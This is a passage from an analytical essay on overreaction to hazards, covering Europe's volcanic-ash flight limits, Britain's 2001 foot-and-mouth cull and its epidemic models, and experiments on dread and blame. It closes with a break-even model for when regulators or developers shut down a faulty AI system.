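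In May 2010 regulators relaxed the limits further, allowing short flights in ash concentrations between 2 and 4 mg/m³. A year later another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, ejected about three times as much material as Eyjafjallajökull, but airlines cancelled only 1% of European flights over three days. The graded limit may have helped, and so may the weather, since the winds that carried ash over Europe in 2010 blow only about 6% of the time.

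IMechE had recommended flying test aircraft through real ash and inspecting their engines afterwards. Direct evidence about engines came in 2015, when NASA and its partners instead fed ash into a jet engine in a test programme that Morton describes. At 1 mg/m³ the ash eroded compressor blades and left glassy deposits, but the engine performed normally. At 10 mg/m³ its performance suffered, but it had not failed after 14 hours of exposure. These results suggest that the 2010 limit was set cautiously with regard to sudden failure, though they come from a single engine. They also show that low concentrations of ash can shorten an engine's life.

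Engine makers have since moved towards dosage limits, which account for exposure time as well as ash concentration. Clarkson's maximum safe dose ranges from four hours at 1 mg/m³ to one hour at 4 mg/m³, both of which equal the 14.4 g·s/m³ in the Rolls-Royce guidance.

By 2016, Reichardt writes, European practice was to keep most airspace open during an eruption and let each airline decide whether to fly, based on a safety assessment that its national regulator had already approved. The concentration limits had not changed since 2010. This practice is a graduated response, which is also possible with a faulty AI system. It shifts much of the decision from governments to companies, which suffer both when flights are grounded needlessly and when planes fly through dangerous ash.

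Airlines may also be cautious. A Rolls-Royce representative told Reichardt that many would probably not fly during another ash cloud, because not all of them could carry out the assessment. Those that flew might have aircraft out of service for weeks, since taking an engine apart and rebuilding it can take 50 to 60 days and there are too few spares. In a very large eruption, the choice of rule would matter less. Reichardt modelled a repeat of the 1362 eruption of Öræfajökull, Iceland's largest volcano, with the winds of 2010. Ash concentrations above 4 mg/m³ spread widely at every flight level throughout the five-day forecast, which would ground nearly all aircraft in the affected airspace even under the graded limit.

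## The 2001 foot-and-mouth cull in Britain and the models behind it

In 2001 the British government killed millions of farm animals to stop an epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease. Unlike an airspace closure, the government could not reverse the cull. Many of the animals were healthy but lived next to an infected farm. Ministers adopted the policy of killing these neighbouring animals on the advice of scientists who had modelled the epidemic. Vets and modellers still disagree about whether it was necessary.

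### The disease and the trade rules

Foot-and-mouth disease is a highly infectious viral disease that causes fever and blisters in cattle, sheep, pigs and goats. It kills few animals except young ones, but survivors can remain lame or give less milk, according to *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The National Academies' *FMD and BSE in the United Kingdom* describes the risk to human health as small.

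Many countries live with the disease by vaccinating their herds. Countries that export meat and livestock try to eradicate it, because other countries restrict imports from places not on an international list of disease-free countries. Under the rules in 2001, a country that relied on slaughter could rejoin the list three months after its last case, but one that vaccinated animals and let them live had to wait a year. One reason for caution about vaccination was that vaccinated animals can still pick up the virus and carry it. The European Union had ended routine vaccination by 1991 and permitted vaccines only in emergencies. Much of the harm a cull could avert was therefore lost trade, which depended on the rules as well as on the virus.

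### The epidemic and the cull

A vet found signs of foot-and-mouth disease in pigs at an Essex abattoir on 19 February 2001, and a laboratory confirmed it the next day. By then the virus had reached at least 57 farms, mainly because dealers had moved infected sheep, which often show few symptoms, through livestock markets. The government banned all livestock movements on 23 February. In the three days between confirmation and the ban, the virus reached another 62 premises. The Ministry of Agriculture had planned for no more than ten infected premises at a time.

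There were soon too few vets, so infected animals stayed alive longer and spread more virus. In mid-March the government's scientific advisers warned that cases could grow exponentially. Ministers then set a target of killing the animals on an infected farm within 24 hours of a report of disease. Animals on neighbouring farms were to be killed within 48 hours, whether or not they showed signs of disease. The killing on neighbouring farms, known as the contiguous cull, began on 26 or 27 March. A separate cull killed sheep within 3 km of infected farms in Cumbria and south-west Scotland.

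The farm counts below come from *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic* (Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues, 2008) and *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease* (Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues, 2009). The animal counts come from the National Audit Office.

| Reason for slaughter | Farms | Animals killed |
|---|---|---|
| Vets or a laboratory diagnosed the disease | 2,026 | 1.3 million |
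| The farm was next to an infected one | 3,619 | 1.3 million |
| Other suspected exposure, including the 3 km cull | about 4,950 | 1.5 million |
| Signs of disease were inconclusive | 250 | 0.1 million |
| Animals were stranded by movement and export bans | not counted | 2.3 million |

Of the 4.2 million animals killed to control the disease, more than two-thirds lived on farms where nobody had diagnosed it. The contiguous cull accounted for less than a third. *Modeling disease spread* (Kahn, 2009) attributes nearly six million deaths to the contiguous cull, but that is roughly the total for the whole epidemic. Some critics put the total at about ten million, probably in part because the official figures leave out many newborn lambs and calves.

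### How the models worked

Three groups modelled the epidemic while it was happening. Matt Keeling and his colleagues simulated every livestock farm in Britain, using a rule that in simplified form is

rate at which farm A infects farm B = infectiousness of A × susceptibility of B × K(distance)

K is a curve that falls as the distance between the farms increases. The modellers estimated it from vets' attempts to trace where each farm had caught the disease. A farm's infectiousness and susceptibility depend on how many cattle and sheep it has. The computer uses these rates to draw new infections at random. A farm stays infectious until its animals are dead, so slow slaughter gives it more time to infect others.

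In the original version, risk rose in proportion to the number of animals. Tildesley, Keeling and their colleagues later refitted the model so that risk rose more slowly. With their figures for Cumbria, a farm with 100 cattle has a susceptibility of 5.7 × 100^0.41, or about 38, and a farm with 100 sheep has a susceptibility of 100^0.20, or about 2.5. At the same distance from an infected farm, the cattle farm would catch the disease at about 15 times the rate of the sheep farm.

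In this model, killing animals on neighbouring farms reduces spread because it removes some farms that already have the virus but show no signs, and because it leaves fewer farms for the virus to infect. A cull can therefore work in the model even if most of the farms it empties are healthy.

Ferguson, Donnelly and Anderson (2001), of Imperial College London, modelled how farms' contacts changed after the movement ban in *The foot-and-mouth epidemic in Great Britain*. They predicted that faster slaughter would slow the epidemic, but that rapid control required culling or vaccinating around each outbreak, and that culling would be more effective. *Mathematical predictions for foot and mouth disease*, in The Scientist, reported that they favoured killing sick animals within 24 hours and then culling within 1.5 km.

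The third model was InterSpread, which also simulated chance spread between individual farms. *Challenges to the Application of Spatially Explicit Stochastic Simulation Models for Foot-and-Mouth Disease Control* describes how researchers used it during the epidemic to compare strategies. Its users, who included government vets, also favoured quick slaughter combined with some pre-emptive culling. The groups' agreement was reassuring, but less so than three independent results would have been, because they all used the same few weeks of official data.

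### The case against the cull

Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor (2006) wrote in *Use and abuse of mathematical models* that "unvalidated predictive models" had driven the policy, and they accused its supporters of scientific opportunism. Much of the detailed criticism comes from Leonard Mansley, a government vet.

Mansley's *The Challenge of FMD Control in the 2001 UK FMD Epidemic* (2004) concludes that the spread was under control by 22 March, before the contiguous cull began. It dates the peak in confirmed cases to 27 March and allows five days between infection and visible signs. The National Audit Office dates the peak to 30 March, when there were 50 confirmed cases in a day. With that later peak, new infections would still have started to fall before the cull, on about 25 March. *Destructive tension* (Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues, 2011) gives the credit to the movement ban and the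 traditional policy of slaughtering infected animals and their known contacts.

The dates are good evidence that the contiguous cull did not turn the epidemic round. They don't show that it made no difference afterwards, because an epidemic can decline quickly or slowly. If each infected farm infects R others on average, and R is below 1, then

further infected farms = farms infected now × R / (1 − R)

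Suppose, as an invented example, that 300 farms are infected. Cases will fall whether R is 0.9 or 0.7, but the disease will spread to another 2,700 farms before it dies out if R is 0.9, and to only 700 if R is 0.7.

Mansley also compares regions. In north Cumbria, which had about 700 infected farms, officials never fully carried out the contiguous cull, and half of the neighbouring farms kept their animals. Yet cases rose and fell there just as they did in the rest of the country. But north Cumbria also had the 3 km sheep cull, which makes it less useful as a natural experiment. Tildesley and colleagues found that at the height of the policy, the Carlisle control centre, which covered the area, was pre-emptively culling the animals on more than four farms for each infected one. That was within the range of other regions, although many of the farms kept only sheep.

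The critics have stronger evidence against the 3 km cull itself. It was meant to find sheep with hidden infections, but blood tests on 115 of the culled flocks found signs of infection in only two according to Mansley's 2004 paper, or one according to the 2011 paper. The cull also took weeks to complete, so any flock that was infectious at the start had plenty of time to pass on the virus.

Few of the farms emptied by pre-emptive culls of any kind had the disease. Tildesley and colleagues accept estimates as low as a few per cent. Some of the farms declared infected may not have had it either. Laboratories tested samples from 1,720 of them and confirmed the virus or antibodies to it in 1,320. A negative result doesn't prove that a farm was free of the disease, but from late March vets could declare a farm infected on visible signs alone. Each declaration put neighbouring farms' animals at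 risk of being culled. On average there were 1.8 contiguous culls per infected farm. At that rate, the 400 farms with negative results would have led to culls on about 700 neighbouring farms.

Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues object to the models' inputs too, which they say included data from dissimilar epidemics, inaccurate livestock counts and improbable assumptions about when animals become infectious and how much virus they emit. The models' geography was also crude. Keeling's group had a single map point for each farm, usually the farmhouse, and inferred which farms were neighbours from these points and the farms' areas. *Foot and mouth disease epidemiology in relation to the physical, social and demographic farming landscape*, a thesis that mapped the fields of 4,767 premises in southern Scotland, shows that the distance between such points is a poor guide to which farms adjoin.

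### The modellers' replies

In their 2008 paper, Tildesley and colleagues tested whether the refitted model could predict which farms would report the disease. Starting from the situation on 23 February, it correctly identified about 12% of them, compared with about 1% if farms were picked at random. Even a perfect model could not have done much better, because chance plays such a large part in which farms catch the disease. When they compared one simulated epidemic with another, only 13.5% of the reporting farms were the same in both.

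The model's success came largely from identifying which parts of the country were in danger. Within Cumbria, the odds that a farm reported the disease were only about twice as high if the simulation had picked it. The paper reports that the model gave the right final status for 92% of all farms, but a forecast that nothing would happen to any farm would have been right for about 95%.

This test partly answers the criticism that the model was poorly validated, by showing that it describes the epidemic about as well as a model of its kind can. But the modellers had fitted it to regional totals from the whole epidemic, so the test gives little evidence of how accurate the forecasts that ministers saw in March 2001 were. Data from an epidemic with a contiguous cull also cannot directly confirm what would have happened without one.

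Tildesley and colleagues simulated that counterfactual in 2009. They counted every farm that lost animals, whether to the disease or to a cull.

| Strategy | Farms losing animals (95% of simulations) | Length in days (95% of simulations) |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 10,598 | 220 |
| No contiguous cull | 13,145 (9,499–16,188) | 346 (229–529) |
| Cull the neighbours least at risk | 11,405 (9,105–13,186) | 234 (142–345) |
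| Cull neighbours at random | 10,413 (8,504–11,796) | 208 (138–325) |
| Cull all neighbours | 9,223 (7,525–11,040) | 195 (127–309) |
| Meet the 24-hour target, with no contiguous cull | 11,894 (8,758–14,590) | 314 (148–341) |
| Meet both targets and cull all neighbours | 7,468 (5,815–9,211) | 181 (102–296) |

Officials tended to cull small sheep farms and leave cattle farms, which were in more danger, so the real policy fell between culling neighbours at random and culling those least at risk. By this estimate, the contiguous cull saved between 1,700 and 2,700 farms on average and shortened the epidemic by about four months. Better targeting would have saved another 1,000 to 2,000 farms. The modellers concede that earlier analyses, including those from 2001, had overlooked the poor targeting.

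The ranges are so wide that an epidemic of the actual size is well within what the model produces without a contiguous cull, though one that ended so soon would have been unusual. A small flock of sheep and a large dairy herd also count equally in the totals, so the totals don't show how many animals the policy saved.

The effect of contiguous culling depends on where an outbreak starts. In simulations that began in Devon, it reduced the average number of farms affected from 1,029 to 469. In Surrey, where farms are sparse, it raised the number from 30 to 32. Tildesley and colleagues infer that culling too little is much more dangerous than culling too much. That follows if the only aim is to minimize the number of farms that lose animals, but their calculation leaves out distress, lost trust and all harm outside the farms.

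*Transmission Parameters of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic in Great Britain* (Chis Ster and Ferguson, 2007), a re-analysis from Imperial, estimated how transmission changed as the controls took effect. It had to assume that farms culled without a diagnosis had not infected other farms. Nobody can check this properly, because vets tested animals on only some of the culled farms.

Both sides now agree that the pre-emptive culls were badly targeted and that most of the farms culled were free of disease. They still disagree about how quickly the epidemic would have faded under the traditional policy alone. The contiguous cull probably did shorten it, since nearby farms were at high risk and culling them must have prevented some infections. But Mansley reports that more than half of infections in Cumbria travelled farther than 1.5 km, which limits what culling neighbouring farms could achieve.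 The estimate of 1,700 to 2,700 farms saved also comes from a single family of models.

The value of acting sooner is less in doubt. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee, quoted in Public Finance's *MPs slam Defras handling of foot and mouth*, concluded that the ministry should have banned livestock movements from the first day. Officials had thought the evidence too weak for an unprecedented national ban, and that evidence looks stronger in hindsight. But they could have lifted a ban after a few days, with little harm done, if the disease had turned out to be confined to Essex. Iain Anderson's official inquiry, as summarized by Leathermag, portrayed the government as both complacent and panicked.

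### What each measure cost

The National Audit Office estimates that the epidemic cost the public sector over £3 billion and the private sector over £5 billion. Its later report, *The government is not sufficiently prepared for the increasing risk from animal disease*, gives a total of £13.8 billion in 2023–24 prices. The contiguous cull accounted for only a small part of this cost.

Farmers received £1.16 billion in compensation for animals killed to control the disease. If the money was spread evenly across the animals, about £350 million was for the contiguous cull. Disposing of the carcasses and disinfecting the farms added to the cost, but each infection the cull prevented saved similar expenses elsewhere.

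The bans on movement and exports led to more animal deaths than the contiguous cull did. Farmers could not take stock to market or to fresh pasture, so the government paid them £211 million to have 2.3 million animals killed, mostly to prevent suffering. Some of these deaths were avoidable. The payments were so generous that some farmers applied before trying other ways of keeping or selling their animals. Other farmers kept healthy animals they could not sell, received nothing, and ended up worse off than neighbours who had lost their herds. After compensation, farmers as a whole lost £355 million, about a fifth of their annual income.

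Tourism suffered most. Tourist businesses and their suppliers lost between £4.5 billion and £5.4 billion in revenue, more than ten times the estimated compensation for the contiguous cull. Local authorities closed footpaths across the countryside, including in areas without the disease, and television showed mass pyres of carcasses. The National Audit Office blames both for the losses, and nobody has separated their effects. The pyres came from the slaughter, but many of the carcasses were from infected farms and would have needed disposal under any policy.

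Lost revenue overstates the harm to the country, because many people who stayed away from Cumbria spent their money in seaside towns instead. The Treasury estimated the net cost of the whole epidemic at less than £2 billion, of which the fall in foreign visitors accounted for over £400 million. But money spent elsewhere did not help guest houses in closed valleys. The ministry had barely considered such businesses in its plans, and the Public Accounts Committee said the countryside should have stayed open. It is unknown whether closing the paths prevented any infections, and the National Audit Office recommended research into whether the closures were needed.

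Financial estimates also leave out the distress. Mort and colleagues (2005) asked 54 people in north Cumbria, among them farmers, vets, slaughter workers and residents, to keep weekly diaries for 18 months. The diarists described flashbacks, feelings of bereavement, fear of another disaster and a loss of trust in the authorities, and the distress extended well beyond farming families. The study had no comparison group and could not separate the effects of the contiguous cull from those of the disease, the pyres or months of isolation. *Factors influencing psychological distress during a disease epidemic* summarizes survey research which found that farmers in badly infected areas were more likely to have scores suggesting a psychiatric disorder. This supports the diaries, but it can't separate the effects of the cull from those of the disease either, because the worst-infected areas also had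 the most slaughter.

### Vaccination in 2001 and 2025

At the height of the epidemic, the British government drew up plans to vaccinate cattle in Cumbria and south-west Scotland. Farmers, vets, retailers and food manufacturers would not support the idea, and ministers dropped it. The Netherlands did vaccinate, in a ring around a cluster of infected farms, because it could not slaughter all the animals within four days. It then killed the vaccinated animals. The Dutch outbreak ended in about a month, with 26 farms infected and 268,000 animals dead. That is about 10,300 animals per infected farm, compared with 2,070 in Britain. The Dutch had warning from Britain, so their quick success can't all be due to the vaccine.

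The EU later revised its rules to put more emphasis on emergency vaccination, according to *A Comparison between Two Simulation Models for Spread of Foot-and-Mouth Disease*. Ferguson and his colleagues had predicted in 2001 that culling would work better than vaccination, but Tildesley and colleagues wrote in 2009 that well-targeted vaccination, combined with slaughter on infected farms and their known contacts, would minimise losses. Adding a contiguous cull to this approach would tend to increase the number of farms losing animals, because many neighbouring farms would already be protected.

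Europe had a chance to apply this in 2025. Germany found the disease in a herd of water buffalo near Berlin in January and stamped it out by slaughter, without using the vaccine it had ordered. Hungary and Slovakia, which had 11 outbreaks between them in March and April, vaccinated cattle so that the animals would shed less virus while awaiting slaughter. They then killed the vaccinated animals, as the Netherlands had done in 2001. Vaccination gave the two countries time for an orderly cull and may have protected other farms.

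The trade rules still favour this approach, though less strongly than before. A country that lets vaccinated animals live must now wait six months to regain its disease-free status, down from a year, while one that kills them must wait three months. The disease has since reached Cyprus and the Greek island of Lesbos. Cyprus received new supplies of vaccine in June 2026, the Cyprus News Agency reported. A ban on Lesbos's cheese ended in August, during the tourist season, according to Euronews' *Foot-and-mouth disease* (2026).

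## Experiments and surveys on blame, dread and overreaction

Some Florida nursing-home managers evacuated because they feared blame for staying, and people often suspect governments of similar behaviour. Officials rarely lose their jobs for ordering a needless closure, but they may for letting a disaster happen. If officials respond to that difference, they will overreact regularly and not just by mistake.

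This suspicion is that the public blames officials more for harm from a hazard than for harm from a precaution, and that officials decide accordingly. People also demand more protection from hazards that frighten them.

### Dread

Starting in the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate the risk of nuclear power, motor vehicles, bicycles and other hazards. His summary of the work, *Perception of Risk* (1987), compares how different groups ranked 30 activities and technologies. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, ranked nuclear power first, while experts in risk assessment ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed how many people each hazard killed in a year. The other groups could estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked, but their rankings also depended on other things.

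Researchers asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as how new they were and how many people they could kill at once. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers combined them into two main scales. A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as uncontrollable, deadly, unfair in whom it harms, and able to kill many people at once. It scores high on unknown risk if people see it as new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. The higher a hazard's dread score, the more people wanted strict regulation. Almost 40 years after the first survey, Americans still ranked the hazards in nearly the same order, and dread influenced their answers more than before.

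People can reasonably fear a hazard more than its death rate alone would justify. Slovic points out that an accident can signal worse accidents to come. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it led to expensive new rules for the whole nuclear industry. The rules were an overreaction if the accident was a fluke, but reasonable if engineers understood reactors less well than they had thought. Past death rates are also a poor guide to the risk of a technology that has not yet had its worst accident.

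### Road deaths after September 11

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist in Berlin, proposed that many Americans drove instead of flying after the hijackings of 11 September 2001, and that some of them died on the roads as a result. His first analysis, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), covered the three months after the attacks. He extended it to 18 months in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006).

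Airline passengers flew 20% fewer miles in October 2001 than a year earlier, 17% fewer in November and 12% fewer in December. Nobody recorded how many people drove instead, so Gigerenzer looked at rural interstate highways, which carry much of the country's long-distance traffic. In the eight months before the attacks, traffic on them was 1% higher than a year earlier. In the last three months of 2001 it was 5.2% higher, and after a year the increase had vanished. He then estimated the deaths:

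extra deaths = (fatal crashes − expected fatal crashes) × deaths per fatal crash

The expected number of fatal crashes was the average for the same months of 1996–2000, plus nine a month because 2001 had been slightly worse than average even before September. The 12 months from October 2001 had 1,505 more crashes than expected. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that is 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the 256 on board the four planes.

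Whether avoiding planes was a mistake depends on how many deaths people could have expected to avoid, which that comparison doesn't show. If one in six passengers had stayed off planes for the whole year, roughly the average fall for the last three months of 2001, and each hijacked plane still had 64 people on board, the average on 11 September, about 13 others would have escaped each hijacking by not flying. Hijackers would have had to destroy about 125 airliners in a year for the switch to driving to prevent as many deaths as it caused, and few people can have expected that, even in the first weeks.

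The number of extra deaths is less certain than the figure of 1,595 suggests. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019) review the dispute in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*. Gigerenzer had reported no tests of statistical significance. When Su, Tran and colleagues ran some in 2009, they found no significant national rise in driving or road deaths in late 2001. They noted that American driving had grown by an average of 2.91% a year since 1970, so an increase of just under 3% was ordinary. It was less ordinary for 2001, when growth before the attacks had been only 0.9%. In the Northeast, where the attacks happened, they found more road deaths and more citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs, but no significant increase in driving. They concluded that stress had made people drive worse. The Association for Psychological Science's *Driving Under the Influence (of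 Stress)* mentions other studies that found more stress among people who lived closest to the attacks.

Gigerenzer and a coauthor answered in 2012 with figures for each state. In late 2001, monthly driving per person was up 27.2 miles from a year earlier, compared with an average yearly rise of 9.9 miles in the previous five years. The increase depended more on how much highway a state had per person than on how close it was to New York, and deaths rose most where driving rose most. The earlier test had compared only nine monthly totals, too few to detect such a change reliably. But deaths per mile driven also rose, especially in the Northeast, so stress may explain part of the increase in deaths.

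*Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) adjusted for trends, weather and road conditions and found a larger effect than Gigerenzer did, with 327 additional deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in all. Gigerenzer's method gives about 110 a month for the same period, so the two estimates are further apart than their totals suggest. *Driving Deaths and Injuries Post-9/11* found that the fatality rate barely changed in the first 20 days after the attacks, though less severe injuries increased.

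There were probably more than a thousand extra deaths, but dread may not have caused all of them. New security checks made flying slower, and anyone who drove to avoid the queues was reacting to a protective measure rather than to the hijackers.

Fear does not always lead people into greater danger. After bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed 191 people in March 2004, Spaniards also avoided the trains for about two months. But López-Rousseau found in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (2005) that road deaths did not rise and road traffic fell. Spain had fewer cars per person than the United States, and decades of terrorism may have made another attack less shocking.

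Some Londoners switched to bicycles after bombs killed 52 people on underground trains and a bus in July 2005. Ayton and colleagues found that by the following March, people had made 7.1% fewer underground journeys than expected, while counts of cyclists were 10.6% higher than expected. Cyclist casualties in the second half of 2005 exceeded the prediction by 214, or 15.4%. They had already been slightly above the prediction before the bombings, and adjusting for that reduces the excess to about 175. Nearly all of these were injuries, since London normally had about one cyclist death for every 200 injuries. Car accidents did not detectably increase.

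The harm from avoiding a hazard therefore depends heavily on what people do instead. An authority that frightens people away from a service needs to know what they will use in its place.

### Why officials might fear blame

The road deaths resulted from travellers' own choices, but officials have an additional reason to respond to dread if voters will blame them. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains.

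This theory does not predict that politicians will always be too cautious. The strategies Weaver describes include keeping a question off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, passing the decision to someone else, and joining the winning side. A minister who keeps a hazard off the agenda will probably act too late. The theory's premise about voters is also open to doubt, at least in welfare policy, where voters appear to reward governments for expanding benefits about as much as they punish cuts.

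In *The Blame Game*, Hood shows how blame avoidance affects the way governments present events and organize themselves. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish anticipating blame from reacting to it. A needless evacuation could be an attempt to forestall blame, whereas a search for a scapegoat usually starts once people are angry.

A small change to the break-even rule shows how much blame could matter. Let b be the blame that an official expects for each serious harm from the hazard, and a the blame for each serious harm from the response. An official who cares only about blame will act when p × e × L × b > C × a, so

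official's break-even probability = (a / b) × C / (e × L)

In the invented hospital example, a full shutdown broke even at a 3.3% probability of a real fault. If people blame the official five times as much for harm from the fault as for equal harm from the shutdown, the official will shut the system down at 0.7%. If they blame harm from the shutdown twice as much, the official will wait until the probability reaches 6.7%. The blame asymmetry claim is that people blame officials less for harm from a protective measure than for equal harm from the hazard (a / b is below 1), so testing it requires measuring both kinds of blame.

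### Experiments on blame

In *A policy maker's dilemma*, McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) measured blame for failing to prevent terrorism. They first asked 60 students how the US government should decide which attacks to prevent. Just over half chose a balance of likelihood and consequences, and almost nobody thought the government should concentrate on the attacks that would bring it the most blame.

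When people decided how much to blame the government for particular attacks, they largely ignored how likely the attacks were. In the first main study, 111 Princeton students rated how much they would blame the government for various attacks on buildings, bridges and stations, on a scale from 0 to 6. Blame averaged 3.5 for an attack with a hijacked plane and 2.9 for one with a truck bomb, although the students thought a truck bomb was more likely. Students who read that an attack would kill 300 people assigned no more blame than those who read that it would kill 50.

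The second study is more surprising because its participants were 323 members of a professional society for decision analysts, people trained to weigh probabilities. Some rated their blame for each of 14 attacks and others rated the likelihood. They all then rated how high a priority each attack should have in the security budget. For the average analyst, budget priorities had a correlation of 0.63 with blame but only 0.23 with likelihood. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 no relationship.)

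A third study, of 115 adults, found that average blame closely followed how severe and how upsetting people thought an attack would be. The fourth tested whether information about likelihood could change this by showing some of its 180 adult participants a ranking of 12 attacks from most to least likely, which they believed came from experts. Those who saw the ranking gave likelier attacks a higher budget priority (a correlation of 0.67, compared with almost none among those who didn't see it). But the ranking had no effect on blame. An official who tells the public that an attack is unlikely may therefore win support for spending less on preventing it, yet be blamed just as much if it happens.

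Each group in the fourth study had only about 18 people, and the contrast between budgets and blame fell just short of statistical significance in an analysis of individual answers. A bigger limitation is that all four studies concern blame for failing to prevent an attack, and no participant judged an official who had closed an airport for no reason. The results suggest that b is high for dreaded hazards, but they provide no estimate of a.

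*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) comes closer to testing both kinds of blame. In five studies, students judged medical decisions and gambles after learning the outcomes. In one case, a surgeon performed a heart bypass on a man with an 8% chance of dying from the operation. The students knew everything the surgeon had known, but they rated the decision better when the patient survived than when he died. Students who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect such judgements, but their own ratings still depended on the outcome.

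Outcome bias can hurt an official who acts as well as one who waits. If patients die on an evacuation bus and the storm then turns away, the evacuation looks foolish. In Baron and Hershey's gambles, students rated a choice more favourably when they learned that the rejected option would have turned out badly. Officials rarely benefit from this, because no one can see the deaths that an evacuation prevented. Outcome bias alone therefore favours the decision that leaves fewer visible victims, whether or not it is the cautious one.

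Hindsight increases blame. McGraw and colleagues cite an experiment in which people eligible for jury service were much more likely to call a railway negligent if they knew an accident had happened. WYSO's *To Dodge Blame, Officials Prepare Public For Worst* (2011) quotes Kunreuther's observation that people who took no precautions themselves often feel afterwards that someone should have helped them.

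According to WYSO, McGraw and colleagues suggest insulating officials from the consequences of blame. This would reduce the pressure to overreact, but officials may also feel free to do nothing. Hood argues that blame can be useful because it helps establish who is responsible. A compromise would be to judge officials by a written record of what they knew and why they acted, which would make it harder to confuse a bad decision with bad luck.

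### Evidence of doing too little

People often judge harm from an action more severely than equal harm from inaction, a tendency called omission bias. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children, and a vaccine that prevented the flu but could itself kill. Many would not vaccinate their child even if the vaccine was clearly less dangerous than the flu. The highest vaccine risk these people would accept averaged about 5 in 10,000. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions*, argue that much of this effect came from how the question was asked, so its size is uncertain.

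If omission bias is real, whether it favours a precaution depends on the measure. An evacuation or a cull is an action that visibly harms people or animals, so the bias should make officials hesitate. Suspending a vaccine means stopping something that might cause harm, so the bias favours suspension. The vaccine pauses of 2021 fit this pattern because the patients who died of clots could be identified as victims of an injection, while nobody could say which COVID-19 deaths were due to the delay.

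Voters may also reward the wrong kind of protection. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in US counties with presidential election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. A politician who wants votes would therefore neglect a hazard beforehand and respond generously once there are victims, and so might underreact and overreact to the same hazard in different years.

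Near-misses can make people complacent. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) found that people who knew earlier missions had narrowly avoided failure were more willing to take a risk with a simulated Mars rover, as if good luck were evidence of safety. Their later work with Matthew Cronin found that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. A homeowner can become more careful after a storm that nearly destroyed the house, but becomes less careful after one that simply did no damage. In *Commentary on Terrorism and Risk Communication*, Kunreuther (2009) likewise says that people grow complacent about events that have not recurred. McGraw and colleagues cite a study in which people, after a year without an attack, remembered their earlier estimates of the danger as lower than they had been.

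Late or weak action is also common in real emergencies. British officials waited three days to ban livestock movements in 2001, and staff at Hollywood Hills kept residents in a building that had lost its air conditioning. But counting such cases can't settle which error is more common. Disasters that follow inaction lead to inquiries, while researchers may never study a needless precaution that does scattered harm. Studies of harmful precautions are biased the other way, because researchers choose emergencies where they already suspect an overreaction.

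### When officials are likely to err in each direction

Blame and dread should lead to overreaction under some conditions and to underreaction under others.

| | Favours doing too much | Favours doing too little |
|---|---|---|
| **The hazard** | It is in the news and has visible victims | It has no recent victims, or earlier scares ended well |
| **Responsibility** | One named person has to decide | Several bodies can leave the decision to one another |
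| **Harm of the response** | It is spread thinly, or is hard to trace to the measure | It falls at once on people who can organize and complain |
| **Form of the precaution** | Withholding or pausing something | Doing something that visibly causes harm |

Germany's reactor closures in 2011 fit the left-hand column fairly well. Fukushima was in the news, and no family could trace a death from coal smoke to the closures. The delay in banning livestock movements fits the right-hand column, because a ban would have immediately stopped farmers from trading while the known outbreak was still small. During the 2010 ash cloud, conditions changed within a week. At first, officials had to worry about a crash with hundreds of victims. The cost then fell on airlines, which ran test flights and lobbied for reopening.

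The conditions came partly from these cases, so the cases can't also confirm them. A proper test would follow many alarms of the same type, including those nobody remembers, and record who decided, who bore the consequences and how the hazard turned out.

### Blame for AI decisions

Many Americans already fear AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. AI therefore has some features of a dreaded hazard, and a regulator who let a serious accident happen could expect a harsh reaction.

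The polls do not measure how people would react if a regulator switched off a system they relied on. Someone may favour strict control of AI in general and still be furious when a hospital's system stops working. No published experiment appears to have compared blame for shutting down an AI system needlessly with blame for leaving a dangerous one running. In a fairly simple experiment, some participants would read that ten patients died because an official ignored a warning about a fault, and others that ten died because the official shut the system down after the same warning. The ratio of the blame in the two groups would be a first estimate of a / b.

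Without that estimate, we mostly have to infer which way regulators are likely to err. A regulator might do too much just after a widely reported accident, particularly if the harm of a shutdown is spread among many users. If a technical warning arrives before anyone has died, the regulator might instead do too little, especially if earlier warnings were not followed by any harm.

A developer deciding whether to shut down its own system has a financial reason to wait, because it loses revenue as soon as the system stops and its customers may leave for a rival. It may also bear only part of the harm that a fault does to other people. If R is the lost revenue, expressed in the same units as serious harms, and s is the weight the developer gives to harm to others, then

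developer's break-even probability = (C + R / s) / (e × L)

Suppose that the shutdown in the hospital example costs the developer revenue equivalent to 10 serious harms, and that the developer gives harm to others a quarter of its full weight. It will then shut the system down only once the probability of a fault reaches (20 + 40) / 600, or 10%, three times the break-even point for society. Lawsuits and damage to its reputation would raise s and lower the threshold. If the developer fears a scandal more than losing customers, it may shut the system down too readily.

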